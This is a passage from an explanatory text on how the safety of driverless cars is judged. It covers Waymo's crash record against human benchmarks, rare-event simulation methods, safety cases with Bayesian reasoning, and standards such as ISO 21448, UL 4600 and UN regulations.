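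The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, analyzed Waymo's crash record in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer that caused injury or death. The analysis is only partly independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports.

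The two analyses' benchmarks for human drivers differ more than their similar totals suggest. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland, and doesn't add unreported crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there is large by either method, at 90% by its own and about 76% by theirs.

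Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the robotaxi was empty. But this can't explain the drop in crashes of all kinds, or Waymo's finding that its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Koopman points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that risk can rise for one group even when the average falls. Teoh and colleagues found that autonomous vehicles had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers, but they had only three such crashes, and the data are compatible with anything from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 for the benchmark.

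### Updates, deaths and what the record leaves out

Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software and hardware. Strictly, miles driven with an old version are evidence about a new one only if the changes made no difference to safety. Littlewood and Wright studied the related problem of how long the next failure-free test must be after engineers fix a fault found in testing. The repair may have introduced a new fault, so the engineers can't simply continue the count from before the repair.

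The overall trend is reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, close to the present 82%. But a poor release that ran for only a few weeks might not be noticeable in the total. To show that a new version causes fewer serious injuries than the human benchmark, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury (3 divided by the benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles). A large fleet can drive that far in weeks, but only after the release is on the road.

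The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. Waymo counts vehicles, whereas Kalra and Paddock counted people, so the comparison needs a rate for vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Based on figures from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in these areas are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles away from freeways. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over the distance Waymo has driven.

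Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash up to the end of 2024. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a queue of vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If these were the only two fatal crashes by June 2026, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one fewer, the limit would be 1.7, well below the human rate, so the conclusion depends on a single crash and isn't reliable.

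The robotaxi apparently didn't start either collision, but the human benchmark also counts every vehicle involved, regardless of fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a further death after the June cut-off, in which a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, so none of these figures include the event. It also shows that the "whole" includes the remote staff, because the car relies on their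 answers being correct.

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo gathered the data. Waymo had too few freeway miles to analyse, so the regulators who barred its cars from California's freeways in November cannot use the record to judge how safe the cars are there. The record also doesn't show which function prevented the crashes, so it is of little use to engineers for predicting what a change to perception or planning will do.

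### Making rare events common in simulation

Engineers can shorten testing by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur. Suppose a car fails only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard while glare blinds the camera, and then only half the time. If each condition occurs in one minute out of a thousand, independently of the other, the car fails in one minute out of two million. A simulation that reproduced these conditions at their normal rate would consist almost entirely of uneventful driving.

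With a method called importance sampling, engineers make both conditions 500 times as common, so that each occurs in half the simulated minutes. A thousand minutes now produce about 125 failures. To correct for the exaggeration, they divide that number by 500 × 500, or 250,000. This gives the correct rate, 0.0005 failures per thousand minutes, with a typical error of about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need almost 300 million minutes for the same precision.

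Another method, splitting, is useful when engineers don't know which conditions to exaggerate. They run many simulations, keep the ones that come closest to a crash, and restart several copies of each from its closest point with new random events. If a crash requires passing through six stages, and the chance of reaching each from the one before is one in ten, a few thousand runs can estimate this one-in-a-million event.

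The saving depends on how well the engineers know the real world. Low sun that blinds the camera may also make the driver ahead brake. If glare is present in one in ten of the minutes with hard braking, rather than the one in a thousand the engineers assumed, the true failure rate is 100 times the estimate, and the simulation won't reveal the error. The simulated camera must also fail as the real one does. If the engineers forget to make the dangerous situations more frequent in the simulation, importance sampling can give an answer that looks precise but is far too low.

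Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about events that are too rare to test on the road. However, crashes of human drivers don't include those that only software would cause, such as a crash that happens because the software discards a pedestrian's history after each reclassification.

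### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the car at dusk, the main claim might be that it is safe enough on lit, dry city streets at up to 54 km/h (15 metres per second). That claim rests on narrower claims about perception, control and planning, and on a claim that these are sufficient together. Proofs, simulations and road tests each support the claims they suit. Waymo uses such methods to decide whether a release is ready before it goes on the road, and uses the crash statistics afterwards to check that the process works.

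The two kinds of evidence can strengthen each other. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* replies that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking precautions, and that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

As a simplified example, suppose a car causes either a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers or twice as many, and evidence about its parts makes engineers 90% confident in the better rate. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. The probability of this is 90% at the better rate and 11% at the worse one, so by Bayes' rule the engineers' confidence in the better rate rises to 98.6%. Had they started at 50%, the same miles would have raised their confidence to only 89%.

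Evidence about the parts can therefore replace a lot of driving, but only if the initial 90% is justified. Engineers might have reached it by multiplying test results that share a false assumption. *Assured Autonomy* stresses that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so engineers must state its assumptions and how sensitive the result is to them. Engineers can also use one method to correct another. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that hands table legs to a person. Its engineers checked it with formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to improve the models and requirements of the others.

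### What the rules require as evidence

In 2020, Fisher and colleagues found that most standards had little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty. Newer standards address both directly, but let the manufacturer set many of the numbers.

ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without an equipment fault, as when a working camera can't pick out a pedestrian at dusk. Manufacturers that follow it must look for the conditions that trigger such failures and verify sensing, planning and actuation, both separately and together. They must then show that the remaining risk is low enough, including the risk from dangerous situations they haven't yet identified. For those unidentified situations, they rely mostly on statistical evidence from driving and simulation, and must justify their targets.

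UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, is built around the safety case and lists topics that the argument must cover, including perception, machine learning, prediction, planning and timing. It sets no pass mark, such as a maximum braking delay or a minimum detection rate. The developer proposes and defends the limits, and an independent assessor examines the argument. Measurements from vehicles in use must then show whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

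The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 also relies on a safety case. Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, test the vehicle on tracks and public roads, and receive reports on its performance in service. An older UN regulation, in force since 2021 for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, contains actual numbers for response time. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

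v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the stopping-distance formula for a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds, divided by the speed. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The rule makes an allowance for perception too, because it applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

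The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in 2024. Applicants should define the conditions in which a learned component will work, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the component will perform on new data. They also have to show that the component keeps its performance when it is moved from the development computer to the aircraft's hardware. The guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not yet systems that make decisions without human oversight.
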